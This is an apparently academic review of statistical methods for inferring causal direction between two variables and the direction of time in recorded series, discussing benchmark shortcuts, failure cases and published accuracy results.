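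A method could also score well on this collection by choosing the variable with fewer distinct values as the cause. Causes in the collection tend to have fewer distinct values than effects, since people record ages and dates in whole units and measure weights more finely. Without its separate curves for repeated values, SLOPE's accuracy falls to about 73% in Marx and Vreeken's test. Brogueira and Figueiredo checked for this shortcut by keeping only pairs in which both variables had many distinct values. Their method's AUC was then 0.845, slightly higher than before. The remaining pairs account for 39% of the total weight, equivalent to about 14 datasets.

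Synthetic data are plentiful and their labels are certain, but success on them may be weak evidence of success on real pairs. Brogueira and Figueiredo's 2026 comparison includes synthetic collections with additive, location-scale and multiplicative noise. The table gives the AUC for seven methods. LCUBE and bQCD compare description lengths, LCUBE using smooth curves and bQCD using percentiles. ROCHE is a location-scale method, and RECI is Blöbaum and colleagues' comparison of prediction errors.

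| Method | Additive | Location-scale | Multiplicative | Tübingen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCUBE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| LOCI | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| ROCHE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| bQCD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| RECI | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| SLOPE | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Rate-distortion | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The first four methods are nearly perfect on the synthetic data, which match their assumptions, but three of them are close to chance on real pairs. RECI and SLOPE do well on real pairs but are almost always wrong on the synthetic ones. An AUC of 0.01 is far from random, since reversing every answer would make it 0.99. These methods evidently respond to some feature of the data that is associated with the cause in one collection and with the effect in the other. Mooij and colleagues suspected that IGCI does the same. A good score on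 the Tübingen pairs is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a new kind of data, unless one knows which feature the method uses and why causes should have it.

### The exchangeability study

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) try to make synthetic data more realistic. They question the usual assumption that the measurements within a dataset are independent draws from one distribution, and propose the weaker assumption of *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the measurements doesn't change their joint probability.

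Suppose a drawer contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, but they are not independent for an observer who doesn't know which coin it is. The first toss lands heads with probability 0.5. After one head, the probability of another is 0.82, because the coin is probably the first one. Once the observer knows the coin, the tosses are independent. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this form, in which a random draw fixes a distribution and the observations are then drawn independently from it.

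In Brogueira and Figueiredo's model, one draw fixes the distribution of the cause, and a separate draw fixes the mechanism and the distribution of any unmeasured influences on the effect. They searched the Tübingen pairs for unmeasured influences with an unknown distribution, such as genes in the abalone data or location in a dataset on apartment rents. They classify 74.4% of the datasets as exchangeable because they found such influences, and 15.3% as time series. They found no clear influence of this kind in the remaining 10.3%.

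It is hard to see how data could support this classification, because each dataset corresponds to a single coin from the drawer, and tossing one coin can't show whether there was a second. The idea is also not entirely new in practice, since Mooij and colleagues' simulations drew a new curve and new distributions for every pair, so they are exchangeable in the same sense.

The new synthetic data are therefore more informative than the argument for them. For each dataset, the program chooses one of three distributions for the cause, one of three for an unmeasured influence, and one of eight families of functions, such as linear, exponential and polynomial, which gives 72 possible combinations. Brogueira and Figueiredo weighted the combinations so that nine existing methods would score about the same on the synthetic data as on the Tübingen pairs.

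The accuracies differ by 2.6 percentage points on average, but a close fit is unsurprising because 72 weights were adjusted to match nine scores. A fairer test is to choose the weights using eight methods and compare the scores of the ninth. The average difference is then 5.2 points, compared with 7.4 to 18.4 for four older synthetic collections.

They also trained a neural network, SynthNN, to infer the direction from an image of the scatter plot, using only the synthetic data. On the Tübingen pairs, its accuracy averaged 67.0% and its AUC 0.71, with considerable variation between training runs. A similar network that other researchers trained directly on the Tübingen pairs reached 73.3% and 0.77.

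Information from the test pairs entered SynthNN's training, although Brogueira and Figueiredo describe the method as working from first principles. They weighted the synthetic data using nine methods' scores against the Tübingen labels, and they chose one further setting to improve SynthNN's own results. An independent test would need new real pairs that played no part in the design. Mooij and colleagues considered new real pairs the field's most urgent need in 2016, and the official collection has grown by eight pairs since then.

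## When do these methods give the wrong direction, or none?

Real pairs of variables can violate several assumptions at once, so it is rarely clear why a method gives a wrong answer on a benchmark. Constructed examples and simulations can break one assumption at a time. Some violations make both directions fit badly or both fit well, which a careful analyst can notice, but others make the wrong direction fit perfectly.

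### Hidden confounders and measurement error

The barometer and the storm show how a hidden confounder can lead to a confident mistake. Let one fair coin set the air pressure L to +1 or −1, and let a second coin E stand for everything else that affects the storm:

barometer = L,  storm = L + E.

These equations match those in the earlier coin example, with the barometer in the place of the cause, so the residual is again independent of the predictor only when the storm is predicted from the barometer. An additive noise method would wrongly identify the barometer as the cause of the storm, and more data would only increase the apparent support for that result.

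These methods can fail when the barometer is inaccurate. If a third coin M adds an error to the reading, neither direction fits exactly. If M is as large as E, swapping the two columns leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so no method can choose between the two directions.

Measurement error has the same effect, because the true value of a badly measured cause acts as a hidden confounder. Suppose L is a town's true altitude, someone records it as L + M, and the temperature is L + E after a change of sign and units. If temperature followed altitude exactly, E would be zero and the recorded altitude would equal the temperature plus the independent noise M, so temperature would look like the cause.

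A moderate confounder may cause fewer errors when one variable also affects the other. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (Sun and Schulte, 2023) lists the accuracy of nine methods on Mooij and colleagues' simulated pairs. Only one method was less accurate on the collection with a confounder than on the default collection, falling from 52% to 50%. The best method's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs in each collection. But X causes Y or Y causes X in every one of these pairs, so the comparison does not show how often a method would report an effect between two variables that only share a cause, such as a barometer reading and a storm.

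### Selection and feedback

Selection can also make the wrong direction fit. In the table of 100 towns, altitude was identified as the cause because the chance of a flip was the same for high and low towns. Suppose the data come instead from a skiing guide that lists every town that is high or cold, but only 20 of the 45 that are neither. Among the listed towns, the chance of a flip differs between high and low towns but is one third for both cold and warm towns, so temperature would be wrongly identified as the cause.

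| | All 100 towns | The 75 towns in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, among high towns | 25% | 25% |
| Cold, among low towns | 25% | 43% |
| Low, among cold towns | 33% | 33% |
| High, among warm towns | 18% | 33% |

In the guide, the chance of a flip depends on altitude but not on temperature, so the same method now gives temperature as the cause of altitude. Being listed is a common effect of altitude and temperature, and using only the guide holds that effect fixed.

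With feedback, each variable causes the other and neither direction is the whole answer. Suppose two shops adjust their prices to each other until X = Y/2 + E₁ and Y = X/2 + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are coins. Solving the equations gives

X = (4E₁ + 2E₂)/3,  Y = (2E₁ + 4E₂)/3.

Both coins affect both prices, so the residuals depend on the predictor in both directions. A method that tests each direction would reject both with enough data. A method that only compares the directions would find an exact tie here. If the shops reacted to each other unequally, it would generally report one effect and miss the other. Some methods allow feedback, including a 2011 method for additive noise cited in *The Effect of Noise Level on Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (Kap, 2021). Its developers found that pairs with Gaussian noise are generally identifiable.

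### Noise that is nearly Gaussian

In *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026) measured how well DirectLiNGAM works when the noise is close to Gaussian. For a pair of variables, DirectLiNGAM fits a line each way and chooses the direction in which the residuals depend less on the predictor. They simulated a Gaussian cause and a linear effect, with 3,000 points in each of 100 datasets. DirectLiNGAM was right every time when the noise had several peaks, 96% of the time when it had a single peak and a slight skew, and 45% of the time when it was Gaussian.

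The last figure is what you would expect from guessing. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data, called the *bootstrap*, reveals the problem in this case, because DirectLiNGAM returned the two directions about equally often.

### Noise of the wrong shape

Other methods choose the direction that makes the data more probable, which requires them to assume a shape for the noise. Sun and Schulte study what happens when this assumption is wrong. They use the location-scale model, in which the cause can change both the average and the spread of the effect.

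If the method assumes Gaussian noise, the average log-probability of Y given X is minus the average of log σ(X), minus a constant, where σ(x) is the standard deviation of Y at X = x. A wide spread therefore lowers a direction's likelihood. When the noise is Gaussian, the true direction still has the higher likelihood in large samples. When the noise is uniform, the Gaussian model assigns probability to values that never occur, which lowers the true direction's log-likelihood by ½ log(2πe/12) ≈ 0.18 per data point. The wrong direction's log-likelihood may fall by less, especially if X varies less at a given Y than Y does at a given X. Sun and Schulte call the conditional variances misleading in that case.

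Their main experiment uses Y = f(X) + α·s(X)·Z, where a larger α means more noise. For each α, they generated ten datasets of 10,000 points and scaled both variables to variance 1. They tested two methods, CAREFL and LOCI, which both assume Gaussian noise. One version of each compares likelihoods, and the other uses HSIC to compare how strongly the residuals depend on the predictor. With Gaussian noise, all four versions found the correct direction on every dataset. The table shows the results with uniform noise.

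| α | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance of Y given X | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Average variance of X given Y | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy, likelihood (both methods) | 70% | 60% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy, independence (CAREFL) | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, independence (LOCI) | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

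At α = 10, X hardly affects the average of Y, so knowing X removes less than 1% of Y's variance. But X still affects the spread of Y, and an extreme Y is most likely to come from X values where the spread is wide. Knowing Y therefore removes about a third of X's variance, and the likelihood versions give the wrong direction in nine out of ten datasets.

The independence versions do better because they require only the right average and spread. Subtracting the true average of Y at each X and dividing by the true standard deviation leaves (Z − mean of Z)/(standard deviation of Z), which is independent of X whatever the shape of Z's distribution. Estimating the average and standard deviation well still takes flexible curves and enough data. In a larger set of simulations where the assumed shape was right, CAREFL's likelihood version beat its independence version in 49 of 84 settings with 500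 points, but the two were nearly equal with 5,000.

When the assumed shape was wrong, the likelihood version did worse than chance in 289 of 336 settings, and in 110 of those it chose the wrong direction on every dataset. Its accuracy often fell as the sample grew, as one would expect if each data point adds a little support for the wrong direction.

About 40% of the Tübingen pairs have misleading conditional variances. These alone do not make a likelihood method fail, since every dataset in the Gaussian simulations with α = 5 and α = 10 had them. But in real data the shape of the noise is usually unknown. Blöbaum and colleagues' rule takes the variable with the smaller prediction error as the effect. When both variables have variance 1, it fails on exactly the pairs with misleading conditional variances.

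### A curve that does not fit

A poorly fitted curve can leave dependent residuals even in the causal direction. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* by Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026) shows how quickly this can reverse the inferred direction. Its simulations generate the effect by taking the difference between X and a fixed point, raising its size to a power d while keeping its sign, scaling the result and adding non-Gaussian noise. The relation is a straight line if d = 1 and bends more as d increases.

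With 3,000 points per dataset, DirectLiNGAM chose the correct direction on all 100 datasets at d = 1.2 and the wrong direction on all 100 at d = 1.25. The change is abrupt because large samples give precise estimates of dependence. Once the bend makes the residuals more dependent in the true direction than in the reverse, the estimates show that difference in nearly every dataset.

Bootstrapping does not help here. At d = 1.5, DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction in 100% of resamples, because resampling measures how much an answer varies by chance, and any error in the model recurs in every resample. Applied researchers rely on such percentages, as in a 2012 study of sleep problems and depression that Prakash and colleagues cite.

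Very weak or very strong noise can cause a similar problem. Kap found such failures while varying the noise from 1% to 10,000% of the cause's level. Small errors in the fitted curve can dominate the residuals if there is very little noise. When the noise is very strong, the effect is almost pure noise, and the residuals look nearly independent in both directions.

### Units of measurement

Changing a variable's units can change the order inferred by methods that assume equal noise variances. These methods put the variable with the smallest variance first because, under that assumption, effects have extra variance passed on from their causes. Changing units does not affect the direction inferred by additive noise models, because multiplying a variable by a constant does not change whether the residuals are independent of the predictor.

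In the linear Gaussian example from the first section, the noise variances were equal. C had variance 1 and E = 4C + N had variance 17, so the rule correctly puts C first. If we record C in units a tenth as large, its values grow tenfold, its variance becomes 100, and the rule puts E first. If we instead scale both variables to variance 1, the rule gives no order. Ni therefore treats standardization as a modelling choice rather than harmless data preparation.

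The same pattern can reveal the causal order in simulated data. If each variable in a chain equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) show that variance tends to increase along the causal order in typical simulations of additive noise models. They call the agreement between the variance order and the causal order *varsortability*.

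Several algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimization performed very well because varsortability was high, and a simple baseline method matched their performance. On standardized data, the same algorithms found neither the true graph nor its Markov equivalence class. In real data, varsortability may be only moderate or may depend on the units of measurement.

One remedy is to standardize simulated data before testing a method, as Sun and Schulte did with all of theirs. For a linear pair, that leaves only a correlation, which is the same in both directions. With more variables, some information about the order can remain. In the chain, the first variable explains 1/2 of the variance of the second, the second explains 2/3 of the third, and the third explains 3/4 of the fourth. Rescaling the variables doesn't change these fractions. Reisach and colleagues warn that algorithms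 could use such a pattern too. A benchmark that only standardizes its variables may therefore still give better scores to methods that exploit how the simulation's parameters were chosen.

### How much data is enough?

Even if every assumption holds, identifiability guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data. For linear non-Gaussian pairs, no sample size is large enough to make any method reliable for every model the assumptions allow, so no method is *uniformly consistent*.

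Suppose both noise terms are Gaussian except that one draw in a million comes from another distribution. The model satisfies LiNGAM's assumptions, so the direction is identifiable. But 1,000 data points involve 2,000 noise draws, and the chance that any of them is unusual is 0.2%. The data will almost always look like data from a linear Gaussian model, which fits equally well in either direction. At this sample size, no method can be right much more than half the time for both this model and its reverse. A million points could do better, but an even rarer exception would make that sample too small as well.

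Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson showed in 2020 that a weaker guarantee remains, which they call *statistical decidability*. For any chosen error rate, such as 5%, there is a method that gives a wrong direction with at most that probability at every sample size and eventually finds the right one. The method gives no answer until the evidence is clear, and nobody can know in advance how large a sample that will take.

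| Guarantee | Wrong answers rare at every sample size | Required sample size known in advance | Possible for linear, non-Gaussian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform consistency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistical decidability | Yes | No | Yes, without hidden confounders |
| Consistency in the limit | No | No | Yes; with hidden confounders, only under faithfulness |

A consistent method is guaranteed to find the right direction only in the limit of infinite data. In linear Gaussian models with several variables, conditional independence can identify some directions, but for any consistent method there are cases where it is very likely to give the right direction at one sample size and the wrong one at a larger sample size.

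Genin (2021), in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models*, proves that such reversals can return in non-Gaussian models if there may be hidden confounders. The proof relies on the fact that data in which X causes Y can be arbitrarily similar to data in which Y causes X and hidden variables affect both. An example shows how this is possible. Let U and V be non-Gaussian, let G₁ and G₂ be Gaussian with variance 1, let all four be independent, and let

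X = U + G₁,  Y = X + V + G₂.

The sum H = G₁ + G₂ and half the difference R = (G₁ − G₂)/2 are also independent Gaussian variables. Substituting them gives

Y = U + V + H,  X = Y/2 + (U − V)/2 + R.

In the second model, Y causes X, and U and V are hidden confounders. LiNGAM's assumptions exclude this exact model because H and R are Gaussian. Faithfulness also excludes it, because the direct effect of V on X cancels its effect through Y. But if H and R are very slightly non-Gaussian and the cancellation is very slightly imperfect, these assumptions allow the model, and it produces almost the same data as the first model.

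Stronger assumptions can restore uniform consistency by excluding such near misses. For methods that use conditional independence, the added assumption is usually that real associations are never too weak. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends an assumption of this kind from linear Gaussian models to any smooth distribution. Its algorithm gives uniformly consistent estimates of some causal effects and returns "can't tell" for the others. Genin thinks that assumptions strong enough to give uniform consistency for linear non-Gaussian models would probably be implausible.

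### Testing each direction separately

Most software for these methods always returns a direction. In their paper on statistical inference, Prakash and colleagues propose a procedure that can return no direction. It tests two hypotheses: that the chosen type of model fits from X to Y with noise independent of X, and that it fits from Y to X with noise independent of Y. Each hypothesis can be rejected or not, so there are four possible outcomes. For linear models, they use a 2014 test by Arnab Sen and Bodhisattva Sen, which uses HSIC to check jointly that the relation is linear and the noise is independent.

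| | Y → X rejected | Y → X not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **X → Y rejected** | No answer: the type of model may be wrong | Favours Y → X |
| **X → Y not rejected** | Favours X → Y | No answer: too little data, or both directions fit |

Hoyer and colleagues already allowed for all four outcomes in 2008. Prakash and colleagues add a formal account of what each outcome means, and a bootstrap that repeats both tests on resampled data to measure how often each outcome occurs.

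They compared the procedure with DirectLiNGAM on simulated data in which X causes Y, again with 100 datasets of 3,000 points per row.

| Simulated data | DirectLiNGAM right | Two tests right | Two tests wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, non-Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Curve with d = 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% (both rejected) |
| Curve with d = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% (both rejected) |
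| Straight line, slightly non-Gaussian noise | 96% | 70% | 0% | 30% (mostly neither rejected) |
| Straight line, all Gaussian | 45% | 0% | 0% | 100% (neither rejected) |

The procedure never gave a wrong direction, and the type of non-answer matched the violated assumption. But with slightly non-Gaussian noise, the tests left 30% of datasets undecided, while DirectLiNGAM was wrong on only 4%. Since real relations are almost never exactly linear, a large enough sample will usually make the tests reject both directions.

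Prakash and colleagues also tried a post-nonlinear model, with a logarithm inside and a hyperbolic tangent outside. The tests were always right when given the correct functions and always inconclusive when a straight line replaced either or both. In practice one would have to estimate the functions, which Prakash and colleagues did not try to do.

On real data, they chose three Tübingen pairs whose scatter plots looked roughly linear. DirectLiNGAM got all three wrong.

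- **Speed of a ball at two points on a track, 94 runs.** The tests correctly favoured the earlier speed as the cause. This outcome occurred in 62% of resamples, while both directions were rejected in 29%.
- **The same on a track with a shorter acceleration zone, 202 runs.** The tests rejected neither direction, and did so in half of the resamples.
- **Daily temperature and ozone in Switzerland, 365 days.** The tests rejected both directions. Other researchers had found that a linear model becomes tenable for these data if it includes one hidden confounder.

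Three selected pairs can't show how often the procedure is right. The simulations also don't cover the kind of error shown by the constructed examples above. With an accurate barometer, exactly one direction fits, so with enough data a version of the procedure suited to the model would infer that the barometer causes the storm. The skiing guide would lead to the same kind of error. Testing both directions can detect a hidden confounder or selection only if it spoils the fit in both. Prakash and colleagues leave the effects of confounding, feedback and dependent observations to future work.

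The procedure is also hard to extend to several variables. Testing each pair separately could suggest that X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₃, and X₃ causes X₁, which is impossible in a graph without cycles.

### Comparing how clearly each direction fails

When both directions fail, one could still ask which fails more clearly. This is the idea behind CDSP, the method in Prakash and colleagues' earlier paper, which borrows from the theory of statistical power, the probability that a test rejects a false hypothesis. For each direction, it estimates the average θ of the test statistic, its standard deviation σ and the threshold c above which the test rejects. It then computes

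I = (θ − c)/σ,

and takes the direction with the smaller value as causal. Suppose the statistic averages 0.010 for X → Y, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and 0.008 for Y → X, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The threshold is 0.002 for both. DirectLiNGAM would choose Y → X because 0.008 is smaller. CDSP gives 2 for X → Y and 6 for Y → X, so it chooses X → Y.

The method assumes that the wrong direction fails more clearly than the causal direction. Prakash and colleagues argue that the only fault in the causal direction is a badly chosen curve, while the wrong direction also has dependent noise. But in the simulations with curved relations, the wrong direction did not always fail more clearly.

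| d | 1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDSP right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 57% | 0% |
| DirectLiNGAM right | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CDSP tolerates more curvature than DirectLiNGAM. Tripling the sample to 9,000 points raises CDSP's accuracy to 94% at d = 1.4 and 65% at d = 1.5. At d = 3 the assumption is false, so more data would not help. One can't check the assumption on a real pair without already knowing the direction, although a plot would reveal a bend as strong as d = 3.

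On 100 Tübingen pairs, CDSP was right on 62 and LiNGAM on 44. CDSP's bootstrap percentages were also more informative. When at least 90% of a method's resamples agreed on a direction, CDSP was wrong on 6 of 27 pairs and LiNGAM on 28 of 57. On the 34 pairs that a statistical criterion classed as roughly linear, CDSP was right on 27 and LiNGAM on 21. But LiNGAM assumes linear relations, so it is a weak baseline for a collection with so many curved ones. Weighting all pairs equally also counts related pairs, such as the seven from the abalone data, as separate evidence.

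For ozone and temperature, CDSP chooses temperature as the cause, and 63% of resamples support that choice. This agrees with the benchmark's label, but CDSP alone does not show that the two tests reject a linear model in both directions.

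## Can independence show which way a recorded sequence ran in time?

Methods for telling cause from effect can also be applied to undated measurements that may be in forward or reverse order, with the past as the cause and the next value as the effect. The answers are easier to check than those about cause and effect. Pairs with a known causal direction are scarce, but almost every recorded series has a known time order, as Bauer, Schölkopf and Peters (2016) point out in *The Arrow of Time in Multivariate Time Series*.

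A trend could give the order away, so the theory considers *stationary* series, in which the probabilities of any stretch of values don't depend on when the stretch begins. The simplest model is a first-order autoregression,

X_t = φX_{t−1} + E_t,

where φ lies between −1 and 1. The noise term E_t, also called the *innovation*, is independent of all earlier values.

If the innovations are Gaussian, the joint distribution of any stretch of the series is also Gaussian, so its means, variances and covariances determine it completely. Values h steps apart have correlation φ^h whichever comes first. The reversed series therefore has the same joint distribution as the original, and no statistical method can distinguish them.

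Now let φ = 1/2 and let a fair coin set each E_t to +1/2 or −1/2. The correlations are the same as in the Gaussian series with φ = 1/2, but X_t is uniform between −1 and 1. In the true direction, the residual X_t − X_{t−1}/2 is just the coin, which is independent of the past. In reverse, the best linear prediction of X_{t−1} is X_t/2. But half of X_{t−1} lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so X_t is positive exactly when the coin added 1/2. The later value thus reveals the coin, and with it the earlier value: if X_t is 0.7, X_{t−1} must have been 0.4. The backward residual is

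X_{t−1} − X_t/2 = 1.5X_t − 1 if X_t is positive, and 1.5X_t + 1 if it is negative.

This residual is uncorrelated with X_t, yet X_t determines it completely.

The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the model being linear. Each value can be computed exactly from the one after it by doubling that later value, then subtracting 1 if it was positive or adding 1 if it was negative. A method that allowed functions with jumps would therefore fit the sequence perfectly in both directions. And if a machine had produced the data by applying this doubling rule to a random starting value, the linear model would fit only the reversed record, and the test would mistake the end of the sequence for its beginning.

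### Theorem and test

*Detecting the Direction of Causal Time Series* (Peters, Janzing and colleagues, 2009) proves the general result for ARMA (autoregressive moving average) models, in which each value is a weighted sum of a few earlier values, a few earlier innovations and a new innovation. If a series follows such a model and really depends on its earlier values, a reversed model with independent noise exists if and only if the innovations are Gaussian.

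The proof extends the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, on which LiNGAM also relies, to infinite sums. For φ = 1/2, the later value and the backward residual are

X_t = E_t + E_{t−1}/2 + E_{t−2}/4 + …

X_{t−1} − X_t/2 = −E_t/2 + (3/4)(E_{t−1} + E_{t−2}/2 + …).

Every innovation appears in both sums, so the sums can be independent only if the innovations are Gaussian. The theorem excludes models without an autoregressive part because some of them, such as X_t = E_t + E_{t−1}, have the same distribution in both time directions whatever the noise.

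Peters and colleagues fit an ARMA model to the series in each direction and use HSIC to test whether the residuals are independent of the preceding values. They choose a direction only if the test rejects independence in the other direction but not in that one, and the two p-values are far enough apart. For a simulated series with uniform noise, the p-values were 0.67 forwards and 0.0001 backwards. If the residuals look Gaussian, or depend on the preceding values in both directions, the method returns no answer.

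The main test on real data used electrical recordings of one person's brain activity (EEG). Five seconds from each of 118 channels were cut into 1,180 series of 500 points. Up to 82% of the method's decisions were correct. But according to *On the entropy production of time series with unidirectional linearity* (2009), the method decided only about 4% of the series, or roughly 47, at the settings that gave this accuracy. At looser settings it decided more series, less accurately but still better than chance. The evidence is weaker than the number of series suggests, because all the series come from the same five seconds in one brain.

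LiNGAM did worse on these data. When Peters and colleagues cut each series into short windows and treated them as separate samples, 46% to 66% of LiNGAM's decisions were correct, depending on the window length. A classifier in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015) matched the 82% without assuming a linear model, but it needed 10,000 other series for training. Temporal order seems easier to infer from river discharge. In *Causal discovery in heavy-tailed models* (2019), a method designed for extreme values put seven successive days in the right order at 11 of 12 measuring stations, and two versions of LiNGAM did so at 9 and 11.

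### Several series at once

Bauer and colleagues extend the theorem to several series that influence each other. For first-order models with an invertible coefficient matrix, a reversed model exists only if every noise component is Gaussian, so one non-Gaussian component is enough to identify the direction. In their simulations with five series, the test still worked when four noise components were Gaussian. They also prove that, for first-order models that are not reversible, comparing HSIC values finds the right direction as the record grows.

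Their economic example uses quarterly growth in the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States from 1980 to 2011. The test was inconclusive for each country alone, but gave the correct direction when applied to all three together. Allowing inconclusive results prevented two errors, because choosing the direction with the smaller HSIC value would have been wrong for Canada and the United States. For daily returns on 50 NASDAQ shares, the test was always inconclusive, whether applied to groups of 3, 5 or 10 shares or to all 50 together. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit of the linear model.

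### Video

Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014) applied the same idea to film in *Seeing the Arrow of Time*. They collected 180 YouTube clips, 25 of which the uploaders had reversed, and avoided obvious cues such as moving cars and clock hands. To apply the independence test, they tracked moving points, modelled each point's velocity as a linear function of its previous two velocities plus noise, and tested the residuals in both directions. They then decided each clip's direction by a vote across its tracks.

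| Data | Decided | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, strict settings | about 4% of 1,180 series | about 82% of those decided |
| Growth in three countries, separately | 0 of 3 | – |
| Growth in three countries, jointly | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| NASDAQ returns | none | – |
| Video, strict settings | 5 of 180 clips | 4 |
| Video, lenient settings | 101 of 180 clips | 58 |

Neither video result is clearly better than chance. Tossing a coin for each clip would get at least 4 of 5 right 19% of the time, and at least 58 of 101 right about 8% of the time. Pickup and colleagues say the assumptions rarely hold in their clips.

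Two methods that don't test independence did much better. One learned which small patterns of motion are typical of each direction, such as billowing steam or the inverse splash of a boy rising out of a pool. It was right on 90%, 77% and 75% of the clips in three test sets. It compared each clip with its own reversal, so it could not benefit from most clips running forwards. The other method counted how often separate moving regions merged. When time runs forwards, merging should be rarer than splitting, such as a cue ball scattering a pack of snooker balls. This method was right on 70% to 73% of clips. On 13 clips of rolling tennis balls, filmed so that video compression could not reveal the direction, each method made one mistake.

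People also make mistakes when judging whether a video is running forward or backward. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) cites an experiment in which viewers misjudged 39% of reversed clips but only 9% of forward ones. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) found in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* that AI models for answering questions about video also struggled to tell the direction. They improved one by rewarding it for interpreting a clip and its reversal differently.

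### Irreversible, but in which direction?

Much recent work tests instead whether a series differs statistically from its reversal at all. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher (2025), in *Identifying statistical indicators of temporal asymmetry using a data-driven approach*, computed 6,082 statistics on simulated series from 35 systems, 20 of them irreversible, and on the same series reversed. Reversal did not change 1,414 of the statistics, including the mean and the ordinary autocorrelation. Every irreversible system could be detected by at least one statistic, but no single statistic could detect them all. The comparison uses only the size of the change under reversal, not its sign, so it does not show which end of a series came first.

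With several series, even Gaussian data can be irreversible. Let A be Gaussian noise and let B repeat A one step later. Today's B is correlated with yesterday's A, but today's A is not correlated with yesterday's B. Reversing the record swaps the two roles. Bhandari (2026), in *Measuring the Arrow of Time*, measures this difference as

Q_BA = ½[cov(B today, A yesterday) − cov(A today, B yesterday)],

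which is 1/2 here if A has variance 1, and −1/2 in reverse. This doesn't contradict Bauer and colleagues' theorem, which concerns whether some linear model with independent noise fits in each direction. One does: B follows A in the first, and A follows B in the second. Someone who knows the time order learns from Q which series leads, and someone who knows which series leads learns the time order. Without either piece of knowledge, Q settles neither question.

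Bhandari tests for irreversibility by repeatedly reversing randomly chosen blocks of the record and checking whether the measure is unusually large for the original. If the series is reversible and the blocks are independent, the false positive rate is exact at any sample size. The measure misses some irreversible systems, such as when one series depends only on the square of another's previous value, unless one adds squares to the data.

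Sampling can also hide or distort direction. Photographs of a clock's second hand taken once a minute show no movement, and those taken every 45 seconds make it seem to turn backwards. Even a real asymmetry in time may not come from one series influencing another. News that breaks during the London afternoon affects Tokyo's closing prices only on the next calendar day, so London will seem to lead Tokyo even if both markets respond only to the news.

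A Granger causality test measures whether one series helps to forecast another, but that does not show that the first leads the second. In one of Bhandari's simulations, the test found a predictive effect in every sample even though the system was exactly reversible.

### Entropy and the direction of time

In physics, the usual sign of time's direction is that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. A stationary series has constant entropy, so this sign does not reveal its direction. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, propose that rising entropy and the asymmetry between cause and effect have a common origin. They postulate that if someone prepares a system's initial state s without knowledge of the law D that will act on it, then s and D share no algorithmic information. This is the independence of cause and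 mechanism, with the initial state as the cause and the law as the mechanism.

Following a proposal by Charles Bennett, they treat the Kolmogorov complexity of an exactly specified state as its entropy. Suppose the law is reversible, so that each final state comes from only one initial state. Then, up to a constant,

K(s) = K(s | D) = K(D(s) | D) ≤ K(D(s)).

By the postulate, knowing the law does not shorten the description of the initial state. Given the law, either state determines the other, so their descriptions are equally long. Without the law, the description of the final state can't be shorter, because extra information never makes a description longer. The entropy of the final state is therefore at least that of the initial state.

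For example, suppose 600 particles fill a block of 20 by 30 cells in the corner of a grid of 10,000 cells. Describing the block takes little more than its two side lengths, about 9 bits, while describing a typical arrangement of 600 particles takes about 3,300 bits. If a reversible law gathered a typical initial arrangement into the block, the law and the block together would determine that arrangement, so the law and the initial arrangement would share almost 3,300 bits, which would violate the postulate.

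A second example connects the argument to IGCI. Particles fly towards an uneven wall at positions x spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and return at positions y = x². Only the final positions contain information about the wall. The entropy of the positions alone falls by 0.31 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), so assuming that this entropy must rise would give the wrong order, while IGCI gives the right one.

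The inequality rules out a fall in entropy but doesn't imply a rise. If the initial state is typical, its complexity is near the maximum and can hardly grow. Growth therefore requires a simple initial state, as in the *past hypothesis*, the standard assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. The law also limits the growth, because the final state can't be more complex than the initial state and the law together. Repeating a simple rule a million times adds only about 20 bits of complexity, enough to record the number of steps, while a gas's ordinary entropy could rise by thousands of bits. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) allows faster growth by including random events in the law, so the postulate mainly requires the initial state to be independent of those events.

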